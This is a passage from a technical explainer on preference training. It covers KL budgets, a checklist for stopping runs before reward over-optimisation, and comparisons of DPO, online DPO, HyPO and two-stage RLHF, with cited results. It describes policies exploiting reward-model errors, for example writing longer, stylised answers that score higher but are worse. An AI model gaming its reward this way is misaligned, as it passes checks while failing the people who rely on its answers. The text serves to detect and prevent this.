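Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model performed disastrously, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward model still wrote good summaries despite moving very far from the reference policy. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't always mean exploitation. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well, and combining the pessimistic reward model with a KL penalty was worse than using either alone. The pessimistic model's advantage was larger on a task of continuing film reviews positively, where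 PET with PPO scored 98.3 and ordinary PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8. Both tasks are simple by current standards, and the models are small.

### Deciding when to stop

None of these methods removes the need to watch for over-optimisation, and the training reward can't reveal it. A developer could use the following procedure:

1. **Choose an independent scorer before the run.** It should use different comparisons and a different base model from the reward model, or criteria that the reward leaves out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge detected a smaller loss of quality than one from another family. The scorer must never become part of the reward, because the policy would then learn to exploit it too.
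2. **Save checkpoints early and often.** In a repeat of the medical experiment, the score on physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, so a check halfway through would have come too late. At each checkpoint, run the independent scorer on the same held-out prompts and plot the result against the square root of the KL divergence. Without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that this square root grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.
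3. **Set a KL budget from a pilot run.** Find the divergence at which the independent score peaks, then limit the main run to about half of it. If the fitted PPO curve holds, this gives up only 5% of the gain. A change of reward model, optimiser or prompts requires a new pilot, because each can move the peak.
4. **Track length and style.** Record average length, the share of responses with lists or headings, and the frequency of stock phrases. A sudden change should trigger a closer look, and comparing responses of similar length helps show whether quality has really improved. Limiting length is not enough by itself, as the medical policy with shorter answers showed.
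5. **Have people check a sample.** Show them responses from the current checkpoint and the starting policy in random order. Include some of the responses with the highest training reward, where overrating is likely to be worst, but report those separately from the random sample. People with relevant expertise should judge technical subjects, since an answer can look thorough and still miss the main point.
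6. **Stop when the independent score has fallen clearly below its best value at two checks in a row,** or sooner if the human raters no longer prefer the new responses. Go back to the best checkpoint, and choose the earlier one if two are about equal. Then test it on new prompts, because picking the best of many checkpoints favours one that the scorer happened to overrate.

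## Choosing between two stages and one

Optimisation can exploit errors in a reward model, so a developer might prefer to train without one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference comparisons. Under ideal conditions, it produces the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy perfectly against it. In practice, two-stage training often does better, and researchers disagree about why.

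### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the Gibbs policy G, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [G(y | x) / π0(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(β log [G(y⁺ | x) / π0(y⁺ | x)] − β log [G(y⁻ | x) / π0(y⁻ | x)])

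The right-hand side no longer contains a reward. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π in place of G and make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π0(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π0(y⁻ | x)])

This is the usual reward-model loss with β log (π/π0) as the score, which researchers call the policy's implicit reward.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B probabilities of 70% and 29%, and B's true reward is higher by 1, so people prefer B 73% of the time. At β = 0.25, the average loss is lowest when the odds of B over A have risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which is the same factor the Gibbs formula gives.

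DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and it generates no text during training. As in reward-model training, pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

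### When the network can't represent the optimum

Replacing G with π is harmless only if some setting of the network's parameters makes π equal to G. Such a setting always exists when every response has its own parameter, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what happens otherwise. DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, using a measure of closeness that depends on how often people compared each pair. In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and start equally likely. The policy has one parameter. Raising it makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so no setting can favour both over response 3. The table gives the results for β = 5.

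| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 2 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 1.03 |
| Best available policy under the true reward | 30% | 37% | 33% | 1.04 |

When most comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO fits them by making the best response less likely, and the policy ends up worse than it began, even with unlimited data and perfect minimisation. Two-stage training with an accurate reward and exact optimisation can't lower the average reward, because keeping the reference policy is always an option.

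A policy with one adjustable number is an extreme case, but there is some evidence that large networks have a milder form of the problem. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Ordinary DPO raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, while AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%.

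### Why a reward model should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two approaches can be equivalent even when the data are scarce or cover few kinds of response. They assume that optimisation is exact and that reward models and policies can express the same functions. More precisely, every available reward function is the total log-probability that some available policy assigns to a response, and vice versa. The simplest version replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output and has three steps:

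1. Maximum likelihood picks the reward function r̂ that best fits the comparisons.
2. Direct training searches the same functions for the best fit to the same data, so it finds a policy whose log-probabilities equal r̂.
3. The optimal policy for r̂ is proportional to exp(r̂), which is the policy that direct training has already found.

With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best of all possible policies, as DPO's derivation does.

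A more general argument uses the data-processing inequality from information theory, by which processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model is computed from the comparisons, and its scores for new responses are computed from the reward model, so the scores contain no information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the comparisons.

The assumption about equal expressive power is plausible, because developers usually build both models from the same network and change only the last layer. If the theorem described practice, generating and scoring new responses would waste computation.

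### Online training wins anyway

To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both the offline and online versions, so that a difference between DPO and PPO could not explain the results. The offline version trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a new training pair. All DPO runs used the same settings except for the reference policy, which was the policy each run started from.

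GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 prompts, with three training runs for each method. Online training from the supervised model beat offline DPO with the same number of updates, and its lead stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the number of comparisons. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second offline pass over the data did. Online training also achieved a better value of the likelihood objective that both methods are supposed to optimise, so flaws in GPT-4o's judgement can't explain online training's advantage.

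Swamy and colleagues then considered five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own responses are valuable in themselves | Theoretical argument | The labels on them add no information about people |
| Offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy | Both versions used the same form of regularisation | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the search easier, even if they are redundant | Added prompts that nearly tripled the online training data | Almost no improvement |
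| Reward models make better use of varied data | Repeated the experiment with comparisons from the supervised model only, labelled by GPT-4o | An online round after DPO still helped |
| Reward models generalise better to new responses | Compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's implicit reward | True, but this needs an explanation itself |

The argument against the first explanation is weaker than it looks, because responses that contain no new information can still make a calculation easier, just as a partly completed sudoku is easier than one with the minimum number of clues. Adding prompts was meant to test this possibility, but it showed only that more samples of the same kind did not help.

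In the fourth experiment, all the comparisons came from the supervised model, and online training from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was mostly relabelling the same kind of summary. But the result would also be expected if much of the usual gap between online and offline training came from a mismatch between the summaries in the dataset and those the policy writes.

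As for the fifth explanation, the ordinary reward model was better at picking the best of many samples, but it was also more accurate on held-out comparisons from the original dataset, so the difference does not arise only on unfamiliar text.

### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. If networks learn simple functions from less data, a reward model needs fewer comparisons than a policy to become accurate. Optimisation then only has to find the best policy for that simple reward, whereas direct training has to search all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward.

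This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, because rewards and policies can correspond one to one even when a given reward is much simpler than its policy. A reward model scores finished text, while a policy has to set the probability of each token according to everything that could follow it. DPO's implicit reward is computed from these token probabilities, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy.

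Three results support the explanation:

- **Model size.** Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its samples nearly as well as models of the policy's size, and larger ones were no better. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy.
- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to plan, writing should be about as simple as judging. An online round after DPO improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.
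- **Word overlap.** The researchers replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know the reference text, and could then simply copy it out. Online training gave no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO did, so there was still room for some.

The last two tests are less decisive than they seem. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to outperform the others. In the word-overlap test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new posts, so its scores may have been inaccurate, and optimising against inaccurate scores shouldn't help under any theory.

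Swamy and colleagues never measure the complexity of a reward or a policy directly. If their explanation is right, the gap should vanish with enough data, but it stayed about the same as the dataset grew. They reply that the dataset is still far too small to determine the policy, which is plausible but hard to check. All the experiments concern one task, and the largest model has 6.9 billion parameters. Even so, no other explanation they considered fits as many of the results.

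### DPO needs broader coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a different account. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. If people compare only A and B, the loss fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's. When the reference policy gives A 70% and B 30%, a policy that gives them 7% and 3% has the same loss as the reference, and the other 90% can go to a response C that isn't in the dataset.

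They prove that the problem remains even if the implicit rewards of A and B are almost exactly right. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.01 in both can leave 18% of the probability for C. If the reference policy gives C zero probability, the KL divergence is then infinite. Two-stage training avoids this because it calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the optimal policy's divergence is at most 2R/β.

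For both DPO and two-stage training, the shortfall is at most proportional to a coverage factor times the root-mean-square reward error on the reference policy's responses. The factor is the largest ratio π/π0 over all policies for DPO, but only over policies within the KL limit for two-stage training. The two-stage factor is therefore never larger than DPO's, though it may still be large. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 40 nats, which allows enormous probability ratios. Huang, Zhan and colleagues designed their chi-squared variant of DPO to restrain those ratios directly.

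Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid, HyPO, which is DPO plus a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own responses. HyPO needs no reward model and no new labels. The table shows results on Reddit summaries, again with Pythia models.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
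| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved on DPO but still had a lower win rate than PPO, so poor control of the KL divergence seems to explain only part of DPO's disadvantage.

Moving probability to responses outside the dataset can also be useful. Practitioners have often noticed that DPO makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely. Song and colleagues explain this with an example of three responses, in which the features of the middling response are the average of the best and worst responses' features. The dataset contains only comparisons between the middling response and the worst. If training makes the middling response 7.4 times as likely relative to the worst, it also makes the best 7.4 times as likely relative to the middling. When each response starts with a probability of one third, the best ends at 87%, the middling at 12% and the worst at 2%. The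 policy has improved even though both responses in the dataset have become less likely. Whether a real network extrapolates this well depends on its features.

### Which model falls short

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works out whether two-stage or one-stage training performs better when the reward model, the policy or both are not expressive enough. It measures performance by J under the true reward, and first assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation.

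| Can reward models express the true reward? | Can policies express the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; two-stage training can do worse |
| No | No, but both can express the same rewards | The two methods tie; online DPO can beat both |
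| No | No, and one can express more than the other | Either method can win |

Shi and colleagues argue that conditions favour two-stage RLHF more often than DPO, because the policy has to represent the value of every unfinished response. This argument is close to the generation–verification explanation. DPO might still seem the better choice when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as in the largest version of InstructGPT.

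They also prove that two-stage training can need less data even when the reward model and the policy can each represent what they have to learn. In their example, a response has two tokens, and only k of the d features of the first token affect its reward. Reward-model training can exploit this sparsity, but training the policy directly can't, because the right probability for the first token also depends on which second token the reference policy is likely to generate, and that can involve all d features.

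With n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least about d/n. If only k = 10 of d = 4,096 features matter and n is 10,000, these bounds are 0.09 and 0.41, leaving out constants. The reward model's bound shrinks more slowly as n grows, so the formulas no longer show an advantage for it beyond about 200,000 comparisons. A slower method of fitting the reward has an error of about k log d / n, which in this example is 49 times smaller than DPO's bound at any n.

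Both ways of fitting the reward are designed to find sparse solutions, and developers do not normally use them. The proof also assumes that the weights for the second token are known. Shi and colleagues still saw the predicted pattern when they used ordinary training on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward, especially when data were scarce.

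These accounts are compatible because Song and colleagues describe what happens to responses missing from the data, while Swamy and colleagues and Shi and colleagues describe how well each model learns from the data it has. A developer with narrow data and a policy that is hard to learn could have both problems.

### Online DPO

Online DPO keeps the reward model but replaces PPO or GRPO with DPO's simpler loss. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small open-weight models from Mistral, describes a recent version:

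1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A pairwise reward model reads both and estimates the probability that each is better.
3. The DPO loss weights the two possible outcomes by those probabilities.
4. The updated policy writes the next pair.

Using probabilities instead of a winner and a loser matters for close pairs. If the reward model gives one response a 55% chance of being better, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 0.2. With a hard label on a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Even a gap of 0.2 can be a large change, because at β = 0.05 it multiplies the odds of that response over the other by about 55. Mistral also rescaled the loss to make it less sensitive to β, and automatically counted any response stuck in an endless loop as the loser.

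Online DPO is therefore a two-stage method with a different optimiser. It fixes DPO's mismatch between the dataset and the policy's own responses, but the policy can still exploit any flaw in the reward model and may still need an exploration bonus like XPO's to find rare good responses.

Shi and colleagues show that, with carefully chosen sampling, an online DPO update points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of J. The approximation gets worse when reward gaps are large or when the implicit reward fits those gaps poorly. In their experiments, scaling up the rewards increased the advantage of policy-gradient training over online DPO.

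### A decision guide

The evidence doesn't support one method for every project. The table suggests where to start.

| Consideration | Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Pairs of responses | DPO or online DPO |
| Feedback | Single responses marked good or bad | KTO |
| Feedback | A program can check the answer | Reinforcement learning, such as GRPO |
| Compute | Enough for supervised training only | Offline DPO |
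| Compute | Enough to generate responses during training, but no reward model | HyPO |
| Coverage | The pairs come from the policy's starting model and include good responses | Offline DPO |
| Coverage | The pairs come from other models | Online DPO or PPO, with a reward model tested on the policy's own responses |
| Distance | A change of tone or format | DPO or online DPO |
| Distance | A new skill that the policy sometimes gets right | Reinforcement learning, with a reward that stays reliable as the policy changes |
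| Distance | Behaviour that the policy almost never shows | Better demonstrations first |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sorts the many DPO variants by the data they need and how they restrain the policy. One variant, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), learns from separate good and bad examples, so it suits products that collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When labellers nearly always agree, DPO can make the gap between two responses too large. IPO (identity preference optimisation) aims for a fixed gap instead.

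The last row of the table applies to both one-stage and two-stage methods. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the better response's odds by 55. If the reference policy makes the worse response 1,000 times as likely, the optimal policy still favours the worse response by about 18 to 1. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that this limit comes from the KL-penalised objective itself, and that when the reference policy favours the worse response this strongly, DPO can optimise a different objective without any visible problem in the loss curve.

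Recent open models often combine methods. Tülu 3 used DPO on preference pairs, many of which included responses from its own policy, before its short run of reinforcement learning. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes online DPO with a pairwise reward model and soft probabilities, on a 5-billion-token preference mixture that included images. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning needs far more infrastructure than DPO but still outperforms it, though he finds the advantage hard to quantify.

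Mistral trained the two kinds of model in the Ministral 3 family differently. The instruction-following models went straight from supervised fine-tuning to online DPO, which the team found significantly better than the offline version at matching human preferences. Mistral trained the reasoning models with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual problems, then with GRPO using rubrics on general requests, and finally with online DPO to improve their conversation. In that last step, the team removed the reasoning first, so the reward model scored only the final answers.
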